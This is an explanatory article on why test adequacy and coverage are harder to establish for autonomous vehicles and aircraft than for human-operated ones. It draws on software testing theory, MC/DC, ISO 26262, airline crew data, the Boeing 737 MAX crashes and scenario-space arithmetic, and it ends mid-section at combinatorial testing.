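# Why test adequacy and coverage are harder to establish for autonomous systems than for human-operated ones

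## What do test adequacy and coverage mean, and how are they shown for conventional systems?

A set of tests is adequate if it is good enough to support the claim someone bases on it, for instance that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Engineers most often argue for adequacy by measuring coverage, which is the share of a defined set of items, such as lines of code, requirements or weather conditions, that the tests have exercised. Both terms come from software engineering and now apply to whole machines as well. Nobody can test a car or an aircraft in every situation it will meet, so engineers test a selection and then have to justify applying the results to the situations they did not test.

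The difficulty of that step depends partly on who is in control. In a human-operated system, such as a conventional car or aircraft, a person makes the moment-to-moment decisions. An autonomous system perceives, decides and acts without a human in continuous control. In September 2025, the US Department of Defense (DoD) compared the two in guidance for people who carry out developmental test and evaluation (DT&E), the testing done while a system is being developed. According to DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, adequacy and coverage are a problem for every system, but the features of autonomous systems make both "far more difficult" than for traditional systems with human operators.

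DoD's main reasons for this are that the machine must do the observing and adjusting that a person used to do, and that it may meet an enormous variety of conditions. DoD does not measure how much harder the job becomes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) similarly judges that design of experiments, the usual statistical method for choosing test points, cannot guarantee adequate coverage of everything an autonomous system might encounter and do. Testing of conventional systems, the baseline for this comparison, is itself less complete than the word "coverage" suggests.

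### Coverage of conditions and coverage of code

DoD divides the question of whether testing is sufficient into quality, which is the realism of each test, and quantity, which is the number of different test points. Repeating a test doesn't increase quantity, because a hundred runs under identical conditions show only how much the system varies under those conditions. DoD defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". People who work with simulations call the full spectrum of conditions the state space, and people who test real hardware call it the performance envelope. Tests are adequate when they sample that full spectrum thoroughly.

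DoD separates this from code coverage, the degree to which tests execute a program's source code. Code coverage is useful for software components, but it may reveal nothing about whether the whole system has been tested adequately. A team that flew a drone only on calm, clear days might execute every line of its landing software and still not learn how the drone lands in wind.

### What makes a set of tests adequate

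Testers long relied on crude rules for deciding when to stop. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, quotes two that the textbook author Glenford Myers found in common use: stop when the scheduled time runs out, or stop when all the tests run without an error. Testers can follow either rule without finding out whether their tests are good.

*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) sets a much higher standard, under which successful tests would prove a program free of errors. To meet it, the criterion by which a tester accepts a set of tests must have two properties. The criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies it exposes the error. If the criterion has both properties, passing any one qualifying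 test set proves that the program has no errors, because an error would make at least one qualifying set fail, and then all of them would fail.

The argument is sound but of little practical use to testers. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of two decades of this research, reports that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. The properties are also oddly linked. A criterion whose test sets all miss every error in a program still counts as reliable, because the program passes every set.

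Researchers then settled for a weaker kind of adequacy criterion, which Zhu and colleagues write as a function C of a program *p*, a specification *s* and a test set *t*. If C(*p*, *s*, *t*) returns true or false, the criterion is a stopping rule. If it returns a number between 0 and 1, the criterion is a measurement, such as 0.8 for tests that execute 80 percent of the statements. Any measurement M can be made into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold *r* and allowing testing to stop when M(*p*, *s*, *t*) ≥ *r*. Neither definition guarantees that the program works, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that satisfies it remains unclear.

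Weyuker had already proved that test adequacy must be defined separately from program correctness. Suppose that adding tests to an adequate set never makes it inadequate, which is hard to deny, and that a set is adequate only if the program passes every test in it. If a faulty program had an adequate test set, adding an input on which the program fails would leave the set adequate under the first condition but inadequate under the second. No faulty program could then have an adequate test set, which would make the notion useless for the programs that most need testing. Weyuker therefore dropped the second condition. Her notion of adequacy assesses the testing, and an adequately tested program may still be incorrect.

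Under her axioms, tests can also be adequate for a whole program but inadequate for a component inside it. Her example is a sorting routine that only ever receives already sorted data from the larger program. Adequate tests of two components are also not necessarily adequate for the pair, because joining the components creates interactions that neither set of tests exercised.

### Code, requirements, input conditions and expected use

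Measuring coverage requires a list of items to count. Testers of conventional systems use four kinds of list, and each leaves something out.

Coverage is easiest to measure for code, because a tool can list every statement or branch in a program. But the list leaves out anything the programmer forgot to write. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, and return −1 if *n* is larger than *m*. If a faulty version omits the −1 rule, an ordinary test still executes every statement in it. A test with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5 exposes the fault but adds nothing to statement coverage, so a tester who relied on coverage alone would discard it as redundant.

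Requirements coverage counts the software requirements that have tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a NASA guide to the airborne software standard DO-178B, describes how aviation engineers combine it with code coverage. They first derive tests from the requirements and confirm that every requirement has tests for normal and abnormal inputs. Only then do they measure how much of the code those tests executed. Unexecuted code may mean that a requirement is missing from the documents or that the program does something nobody asked for. Engineers are not allowed to close the gap with tests written from the code itself, because the code would then determine both the test and its expected result.

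A requirement can have tests and still be poorly tested if they use the wrong input conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that must set an output to true when altitude is greater than 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 produce both outcomes, but they would also pass if the programmer had put the threshold almost anywhere in between. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 check that the threshold is in the right place. Coverage in DoD's sense also depends on which input conditions are tested, but these include weather, terrain, traffic and much else instead of a single number.

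Testers can also sample inputs in the proportions expected in real operation, so that common cases receive most of the tests. Weyuker resisted making expected use part of adequacy. She imagined the same text formatter being delivered to secretaries who write letters and to programmers. Tests chosen for the secretaries might skip features that the programmers need, and in her experience, people end up using features that nobody was expected to use. She proposed that testers who have checked a program only for certain environments might add that limit to the specification and tell the user.

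### A worked example from aviation

DO-178B requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), its most demanding measure of code coverage, only for level A, the most critical software. A condition is a single true-or-false statement, and a decision combines conditions with *and*, *or* and *not*. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must exercise both outcomes of every condition and every decision, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed. They must also reach every entry and exit point of the program.

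Take the decision "(A and B) or C". Suppose it controls whether a jet may deploy its thrust reversers, where A is "the wheels carry weight", B is "the throttle is at idle" and C is "the maintenance override is on". Three conditions allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Four of them achieve MC/DC for the decision:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
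| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. A decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) makes it possible to test large decisions because it needs far fewer tests than running every combination of inputs. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems from 1995. About four in five of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Running all the combinations of 36 inputs would take 21.79 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

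The four tests in the table would catch several likely mistakes. If the programmer had typed *or* in place of *and*, FTF would come out true. If the programmer had left out C, TFT would come out false. But if the programmer had used an exclusive *or*, which is true when exactly one side is true, in place of the inclusive one, all four results would stay the same. Only TTT, which MC/DC does not require, would give a different result.

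The result also depends on how the programmer lays out the logic. Gay, Rajan and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* that restructuring a program can "cheat" the measure. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a programmer splits the decision "(B or C) and D" into two lines, one for "B or C" and one that combines its result with D. Three tests can then achieve MC/DC for each line, but on the single-line version the same three tests never show that C matters.

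### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testing a coverage measure against real faults is hard because nobody has a full list of the faults in a real program, so researchers usually plant small artificial faults, called mutants, and count how many the tests expose. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that exposed more mutants also tended to expose more of the real faults, even after controlling for code coverage.

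Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to settle a disagreement among earlier studies. Many of those studies had relied on small or artificial programs, and some had ignored the number of tests in a suite. Inozemtseva and Holmes assembled 31,000 test suites for five systems of up to 724,000 lines of code, measured three kinds of coverage, and counted the mutants each suite exposed. When they ignored suite size, coverage and effectiveness had a moderate to high correlation. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically only low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage gave no more insight into effectiveness than simple ones. They concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target.

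Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later disputed the adjustment for suite size. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, they argue that size is not a confounding variable, meaning an outside influence that distorts the correlation. Their objection has force because testers have to write more tests to raise coverage, so comparing only suites of equal size ignores part of the benefit of pursuing coverage. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath and colleagues had studied the more common task for developers, judging one suite rather than ranking several. Across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage predicted the detection of mutants better than branch or path coverage did. Together, these studies suggest that coverage has some value as a warning of weak testing, but much less as a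 guarantee of strong testing.

Part of the shortfall arises because a test can execute faulty code without anyone noticing the fault. Noticing it requires a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test was correct. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs...*, measured how often tests triggered faults and how often they detected them, using programs and tests written by language models. They collected 73,785 faulty programs, discarded 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal, and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task, 6,066 in all. Test suites built to maximise statement coverage triggered wrong behaviour for 32.9 percent of these faults, and suites built for branch coverage did so for 38.9 percent. The tests flagged only 1 to 2 percent of the faults, mainly because their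 expected answers were incorrect. The tests therefore missed most of the faults they triggered, although selecting hard faults lowered all these figures, and language models that see a faulty program while writing tests tend to copy its mistakes into the expected answers.

### What lets a few tests stand for many

Bernot (1991) treats a set of tests as one part of a triple, with an oracle and a set of hypotheses about the program. Passing the tests shows that the program is correct only if the hypotheses hold. For conventional systems, this inference depends mostly on four assumptions. None holds perfectly, but engineers can usually make the system satisfy them closely enough.

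One assumption behind conventional test coverage is that someone can write down the requirements. A finite list of required behaviours gives testers both the items to cover and the answers to expect. This assumption is doubtful for a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Developers can require it to recognise pedestrians, but they cannot write out the rule for doing so, and its code contains no line for "pedestrian" that a test could execute. Some researchers count the network's artificial neurons instead of lines of code.

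Testers also assume that inputs fall into classes that the system treats alike. Three tests around 2,500 can represent every altitude because the program only compares altitude with one number. Autonomous systems are usually tested on scenarios, which are described sequences of events and conditions that the system must handle. One scenario is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, in rain, at dusk. The tester hopes that a system that passes would also pass with the van a metre further on or the rain a little heavier. DoD warns that coverage becomes harder to achieve when small changes in conditions alter the system's performance, since each pass then represents fewer similar cases.

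Behaviour also has to be repeatable, so that one run is enough for each test. If the same inputs can produce different results, a pass is only one sample, and the tester must repeat the same conditions to learn how often the system fails, which leaves fewer runs for new conditions.

The remaining assumption is that the environment is known. Flight software receives signals from particular sensors and switches, over ranges that engineers can specify. Developers of autonomous systems try to specify the environment with an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system should work. The ODD of a driverless taxi might be the mapped streets of one city, by day or night, in any weather except snow. An ODD does roughly what Weyuker proposed for programs tested only for certain environments, and it defines the conditions that coverage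 has to address. But it does not list what can happen on those streets. Makers of conventional cars never needed that list, because the driver dealt with whatever happened.

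## What did the human operator contribute that tests did not have to cover?

In a conventional car, testers check that the machine does what the driver asks and stays controllable when a part fails. The brakes must stop the car within a set distance, and if the power steering fails, the wheel should get heavier instead of locking. Nobody tests whether the car detects a ball rolling into the road, predicts that a child may follow it, and slows down. The driver does all of that, so it isn't included in the requirements or the coverage figures. Without a driver, the car has to detect, interpret and adapt to such events itself, and its tests have to cover those functions.

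Safety engineers have long relied on operators in this way, and the car industry has a formal method for recording that reliance. The method gives a rough idea of how much work passes to the machine.

### How a car safety standard credits the driver

Engineers who apply ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, list possible malfunctions and the driving situations in which each could hurt someone. They score each combination for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the situation arises, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach,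 2018) describes the assumed driver as an average one with standard training and in a suitable condition to drive.

If none of the scores is zero, the engineers add them up. A total of 7 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, the strictest. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault makes a lane-keeping motor pull the steering gently to one side on a motorway. The result could be fatal (S3), and motorway driving is very frequent (E4). If almost any driver can correct the pull by holding the wheel, the hazard is C1 and the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is ASIL B. In a car with nobody at the wheel, the same fault on the same road is C3 and the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

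Less severe or less frequent hazards move up by the same two points:

| Severity and exposure | Driver controls it easily (C1) | Nobody can control it (C3) |
|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | 8: ASIL B | 10: ASIL D |
| S3, E3 | 7: ASIL A | 9: ASIL C |
| S3, E2 | 6: no ASIL | 8: ASIL B |
| S2, E2 | 5: no ASIL | 7: ASIL A |

A higher level requires stronger evidence. Schildbach gives the target for dangerous random hardware failures as 100 per billion hours at ASIL B and 10 at ASIL D. For software, ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, the measure in the thrust-reverser example, only at ASIL D. But the faults in the bottom two rows of the table may matter more for coverage. They needed no special safety measures when a driver was there to deal with them, but without a driver, engineers must design against them and test for them.

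The scores involve a good deal of judgement, and Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* warns that assigning an ASIL requires many assumptions. It quotes the standard's description of C2, under which at least 90 percent of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid harm. Because other traffic participants count, removing the driver does not push every hazard to C3. For example, a pedestrian can still step away from a driverless car creeping forward at walking pace. Schildbach expects the controllability score to rise to C3 in general, since the person in the car may be blind or never have learned to drive.

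Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method for the US road safety regulator. They found that some hazards received different ASILs depending on the level of automation. They also considered how the safety analysis of ordinary steering and brakes might have to change when a highly automated system operates them instead of a person. A brake system already assessed for human drivers may therefore need a new assessment, even if its parts have not changed.

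ISO 26262 also accounts for only part of what the driver did, because it deals with malfunctions, which are departures from the intended behaviour. A driverless car can misjudge a junction even when every part works as designed. Schildbach notes that the safety of the intended behaviour was a trivial or minor matter for airbags and stability control but is a major challenge for automated vehicles. In a car with airbags, the driver interprets the traffic, and controllability scores do not measure that work.

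### The driver out of the loop

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists "driver out of the loop" as one of five main difficulties in testing autonomous vehicles. The safety argument for a conventional car often relies on the driver to respond when something goes wrong. If driver-assistance software misbehaves, the driver can override it, and if a tyre bursts, the driver can steer to the side of the road. Without a driver, the computer must handle all exceptions, including its own faults and conditions its designers never specified.

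Without a human operator, the software has to handle exceptions itself, which makes it more complex and harder to test. Engineers also can no longer count on controllability, the operator's ability to prevent harm when the system fails, so the software has to meet a higher integrity level. Its added complexity makes that level harder to reach.

Schildbach identifies a related change in what counts as failing safely. ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that can switch themselves off when they detect a fault. To test one, engineers introduce a fault and check that the function disconnects and warns the driver, who deals with whatever happens next. A driverless car on a motorway has to keep driving after a fault, perhaps with a camera missing, until it finds somewhere safe to stop. Suppose engineers have identified 50 faults and 200 traffic situations. The function that switches off might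 need only 50 tests, one for each fault. For the car that must keep driving, each fault could arise in each situation, which makes 10,000 combinations.

Koopman and Wagner suggest first releasing vehicles in restricted conditions and relaxing the restrictions in stages. They also suggest injecting faults to find rare failures more efficiently, and pairing the complex driving software with a simpler monitor that can overrule it. Engineers could then apply existing safety methods to the monitor, even if they cannot yet certify the driving software. This is a sensible way to shrink the part that needs the strongest evidence, but the monitor still has to detect when the driving software is wrong. A human driver detects mistakes using the same understanding of traffic that driving requires, and a simple monitor lacks that understanding.

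### How often do flight crews step in?

Some of the best evidence on how much operators contribute comes from airlines, because trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what happens. The 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, by a joint group of aviation authorities, companies and researchers, used observations from 9,155 flights worldwide. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60 percent. Only one flight in ten was flown as originally planned and entered into the flight management computer.

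The group concluded that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system "is designed to rely on that mitigation". Some of this reliance resembles the controllability credit for car drivers. Regulators may approve less precise or less thoroughly assured equipment if they assume that pilots will compensate. For example, a crew may confirm on a map that the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of its displayed position before take-off, instead of relying on an automatic update. Some holding patterns stored in navigation databases are wrong, so pilots have to check the one they select. An autonomous aircraft would need either better data or its own way to catch such errors, and somebody would have to test it.

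The working group defines a threat as something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce safety margins, so the 20 percent figure does not show that a fifth of flights would have ended badly without a crew. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA assessment, makes a stronger claim by restating the figure as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". ALPA, the North American pilots' union, goes further in *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), calculating in what it calls a thought exercise that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

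That calculation starts with about 629,000 successful flights for each accident and counts the 20 percent that had a malfunction. If human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, this gives the published result of about 157,000 (629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8). But the calculation assumes that a pilot prevented an accident every time there was a malfunction, and nobody has measured how often pilots did.

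Pilots also add risks. The working group reviewed 26 accidents relevant to its study of flight automation, so they do not represent accidents in general. Investigators had identified manual handling errors in more than 60 percent of them. In more than half, the pilots had drifted out of the control loop and were unprepared to take over. An autonomous aircraft would avoid some of these errors, but the crew data cannot show whether it would be safer overall. The data do show that crews routinely handle events that an autonomous aircraft's test programme would have to include.

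Holbrook and colleagues point out that airlines and regulators collect large amounts of data on failures but rarely record what people do to make flights go well, so a tester would have few records of these actions to work from. Pilots and air traffic controllers seldom report their own adjustments because they regard them as part of the job. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 percent fully complied with the published height and sideways limits of their arrival routes. The analysis could not explain why the other flights deviated, and some may have done so sensibly to avoid storms. Tests based only on the published routes would cover a way of flying that about seven in eight of these flights did not follow exactly.

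Much of what operators handle is undocumented, so a developer could reach 100 percent coverage without testing it. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that predictions of autonomous systems' safety are "incomplete and inherently suspect" without an understanding of how people contribute to safety.

Crews handle some situations that could not be listed in advance. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a classification of emergencies that Hopf-Weichel and colleagues developed with military pilots in 1979. In a predictable emergency, a single malfunction produces clear signs, and pilots can rehearse the response until it is immediate. In a partly predictable one, the signs are ambiguous or several things fail together, and pilots must work out which procedures apply. In an unpredictable emergency, no procedure exists, and pilots must combine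 their knowledge of several systems to invent a response.

Developers can write tests for predictable emergencies and for a sample of the partly predictable ones. For unpredictable emergencies, they can only test some general ability to cope and hope that it carries over. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust at low height on the final approach to Heathrow. No test designer had asked crews to handle this situation, which British investigators called unprecedented. The investigators credited the crew with keeping the aircraft under control and its wings level until it hit the ground.

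### When the assumed operator was wrong: the Boeing 737 MAX

Assuming that the operator will handle a failure can also hide a gap in the tests. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a clear example. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

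Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the classification determined how strict the safety requirements would be. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined Boeing's reasoning. Boeing had assumed, in line with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

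Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check this, but its testers moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause MCAS to move it. The simulator pilots therefore did not face the distractions that the sensor caused on the real flights: the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

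Three crews met the fault in service. They responded in different ways, and according to the NTSB, none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, in the same aircraft, the captain cut off the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again, and the crew flew on with manual trim and landed. The crew on the accident flight countered the automatic movements more than 20 times in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position shortly before impact.

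NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the certification assumptions and the crews' real experience of multiple alarms and alerts sounding at once. In DoD's terms, Boeing had tested the hazard but had not covered the input conditions in which it would occur. The assumption about pilots made those conditions appear to be covered.

This weakens any simple contrast between well-tested human-operated systems and poorly tested autonomous ones. Adequacy is easier to claim for a human-operated system partly because engineers may assume that the operator will respond competently, without fully testing whether that is so. According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design. In 2019 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions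 about pilots.

Assumed reaction times may be optimistic. Under the FAA guidance that Chandra and colleagues quote, a three-second delay between recognising an autopilot malfunction and correcting it is acceptable for most of a flight. They also describe a 1997 experiment by Beringer and Harris, in which 25 general aviation pilots faced a runaway pitch trim in a simulator. The pilots took 10.46 seconds on average to respond, and only one responded within three seconds. The comparison is loose, because those times include noticing the fault, and airline pilots might respond faster. Still, a safety argument that needs a response within a few seconds should rest on measured response times.

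Removing the crew would remove this kind of hidden gap, because the developer could no longer assign the difficult part to somebody else, but the developer would still need the missing tests. An autonomous aircraft with the same faulty sensor would also receive contradictory readings, and its developers would have to show that it could determine which ones were reliable.

### Operators pass only short tests themselves

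People are licensed without being tested in every situation they may face, so it may seem unfair to ask so much more of a machine. A British practical driving test lasts about 40 minutes and covers only the weather, traffic and road layouts the candidate meets that day. Airline pilots face much longer training and regular checks, but the PARC/CAST working group acknowledges that they cannot be trained for every possible malfunction.

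Even those checks may overstate pilots' skill. Some trainers told the working group that the manual flying exercises in recurrent checks were so familiar and repetitive that they might not measure a pilot's underlying skill. Chandra and colleagues describe a small 2005 study by Au of 16 Boeing 737 pilots who did not know they would have to recall emergency steps from memory. The pilots had trouble identifying failures and choosing the correct procedure. Au reported that airline pilots generally studied the memorised steps only before a proficiency check. Software developers have a similar problem when a product does well on familiar tests but poorly on anything else.

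No examination establishes adequate coverage of a human operator. A driving test works because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. The candidate has had about sixteen years or more of experience with solid objects, darkness, ice, children and dogs, can tell a person from a picture of a person, understands what a police officer's raised hand means, and does not want to die. The examiner takes all this for granted and checks only the few skills that people do not acquire in ordinary life, such as using the mirrors, judging gaps in traffic and knowing the rules.

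Long experience shows that the abilities the examiner samples are also correlated in people. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will stop for one in a dinosaur costume. If a candidate handles a roundabout calmly in the rain, the examiner can reasonably expect the same on a dry day. The record of millions of licensed drivers supports these expectations, which in Bernot's terms are the hypotheses that allow a few tests to stand for many. That record also shows the limits of the test, because new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Some places therefore restrict where, when or with whom new drivers may drive.

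If a driverless car performed perfectly on the same 40-minute route, the examiner would have no such background knowledge about it. The car's ability to recognise pedestrians might depend on features of its training images that no human would rely on, so it might stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat and miss one in a dinosaur costume. Driving smoothly in the rain would not show that it would respond correctly to a raised hand. A pass would be evidence about how the car handles the situations on that route, and perhaps very similar ones. To support a broader claim, the developer would have to test for the abilities that the examiner takes for granted in a person.

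Autonomous cars are easier to test than human drivers in some ways. Developers can put the same software through thousands of tests, including simulated crashes that no one could ask of a learner. If every car in a fleet runs identical software on equivalent hardware, the results apply to all of them, whereas each human driver needs a separate examination. But the cars also share the same weaknesses. A driver who misreads an unusual road sign endangers the people nearby, while a software flaw could cause the same mistake in every city where the sign appears. Regulators therefore have more reason to look for rare errors in the software than in any one licence applicant.

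### Safety drivers and remote assistants

Many autonomous vehicles go through a stage in which people still supervise them. A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and takes over if it seems about to do something dangerous. A remote assistant watches the vehicle and helps when it gets stuck, for instance by confirming that it may drive around a parked lorry. Both make it safer to test on public roads but also make the results harder to interpret.

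When a safety driver grabs the wheel, the test ends before anyone learns whether the car would have braked in time or hit someone. Suppose a car covers 50,000 kilometres with 40 takeovers and no crashes. Without the driver, those 40 moments could have led to anywhere from 0 to 40 crashes. Statisticians call such data censored, because the intervention prevented them from observing the outcome. Engineers can try to reconstruct the outcome in simulation, but the result depends on how well the simulation predicts the behaviour of both the car and the people around it.

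The number of takeovers is a poor substitute for the missing crash count. Cautious drivers take over in situations the car could have handled, while slower ones let it continue. A company could halve the number by telling its drivers to wait a little longer, which would improve the reported results while making the tests more dangerous. Drivers may also switch to manual control before a difficult stretch, such as a school entrance at closing time. The car then never drives autonomously in those conditions, so a map of its routes would overstate its coverage.

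Supervision is also less dependable than it may appear. Brewer and colleagues treat operator inattention as a foreseeable misuse, particularly when the car steers and controls its speed but a person must keep watch. The PARC/CAST working group found that highly reliable systems can encourage pilots to check them less. As a system improves, its supervisor therefore has less reason to stay alert and gets less practice at taking over. If engineers rate a hazard as controllable because a safety driver is present, they need evidence that the driver will still react properly after many uneventful hours.

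When a vehicle relies on a remote assistant, the system under test includes the assistant, the screens and the radio link. Results from a trial in which each assistant watched 3 vehicles may not hold if the company later assigns 30 vehicles to each assistant. Testers have to cover delays, lost connections and several vehicles asking for help at once, none of which arise with a driver on board.

If the vehicle is responsible for requesting help, testers must also check whether it does so when it should. A human driver who is unsure what lies ahead usually knows it and slows down. If a vehicle misclassifies a flooded road as a wet one, nothing triggers a request for help, and its log will show a routine drive until it enters the water.

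## How large is the space of situations to be covered?

A flooded road is one of many conditions that a driverless vehicle may have to handle. DoD sorts these conditions into five groups. Weather has ten factors, including precipitation, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun. Terrain has eight, such as vegetation, obstacles and the hardness of the ground. Clutter includes vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic. A military system may also face an adversary, whose possible actions add many more factors, and it may work with teammates whose numbers and roles vary. DoD estimates that the number of combinations "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions".

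DoD does not show how it reached this estimate, but arithmetic gives numbers of that size. If a tester divides each of *k* factors into *v* levels, there are *v*ᵏ combinations. Five levels for each of the ten weather factors give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Adding the eight terrain factors gives 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 trillion, and twenty factors give about 95 trillion.

Suppose each factor has five possible values, each combination takes one minute to simulate, and the developer has 1,000 computers. Simulating every combination of ten factors would take about a week, but twenty factors would take about 181,000 years. Some combinations cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30°C, but even if 99 percent of the twenty-factor combinations were impossible, simulating the rest would take about 1,800 years.

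### Order, timing and reactions

These figures treat a situation as a snapshot with one level for each factor. DoD points out that different quantities, distances and timing are, in effect, different inputs too. If a cyclist swerves, a van door opens and a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the three events can happen in six orders. If each of the two time gaps between them can have five lengths, one snapshot becomes 6 × 5² = 150 tests.

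Other road users also react to the car. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) explains that these reactions change what the car senses, and so what it does next. If another driver can brake, accelerate or hold a steady speed in each second, a ten-second encounter can unfold in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, not counting the car's own choices.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next. The tester chooses the starting point and the rules that other road users follow, but cannot fix the whole sequence of events in advance. For example, a car that slows down early may never reach the narrow gap the tester wanted it to face. The same test may therefore lead to different situations after a software update.

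The vehicle's memory also adds to the number of situations. Two identical street scenes are different tests if, in only one of them, the car detected a child running behind the van five seconds earlier. In the IDA paper *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues count memory contents, mission and possible actions along with the current inputs. They conclude that nobody could test even a representative sample of the combinations.

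### Why a conventional vehicle needs tests over fewer variables

A conventional car drives through the same weather and traffic as an autonomous one, but most of it makes no difference to the parts that engineers test. The brakes work the same way whether the driver is stopping for a child, a dog or a plastic bag. To test them, engineers might vary the speed, load, slope, road surface, tyre wear and brake temperature. Five levels of each would give 15,625 combinations.

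Engineers do not need to test most of those combinations, because physics lets them calculate the results. On a level road, the ideal braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* is the friction between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second with a friction of 0.7, the car stops in about 29 metres, and at twice the speed it needs four times the distance. Once a few measurements have confirmed how closely a car follows the formula, engineers can calculate much of the rest. DoD notes that learned components may have no such model to predict their outputs, which leaves more to establish by testing.

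The size of the space depends more on how many variables affect a machine's decisions than on whether its maker calls it autonomous. Anti-lock brakes pump automatically, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that they do so by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold, so ordinary testing works well. They expect exhaustive testing to become infeasible as cars combine more sensors and control more of their own actions.

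Human operators also help when the space of situations changes after the design is finished. DoD gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb intended for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews later needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. If an autonomous aircraft that navigates by GPS has to fly where GPS is unavailable, no crew is on board to improvise, so testers have to find out whether the aircraft can operate there.

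### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Combinatorial testing is a long-established way to reduce these numbers. It relies on the idea that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. Testers can then cover every combination of values for each small group of factors without running every complete combination.

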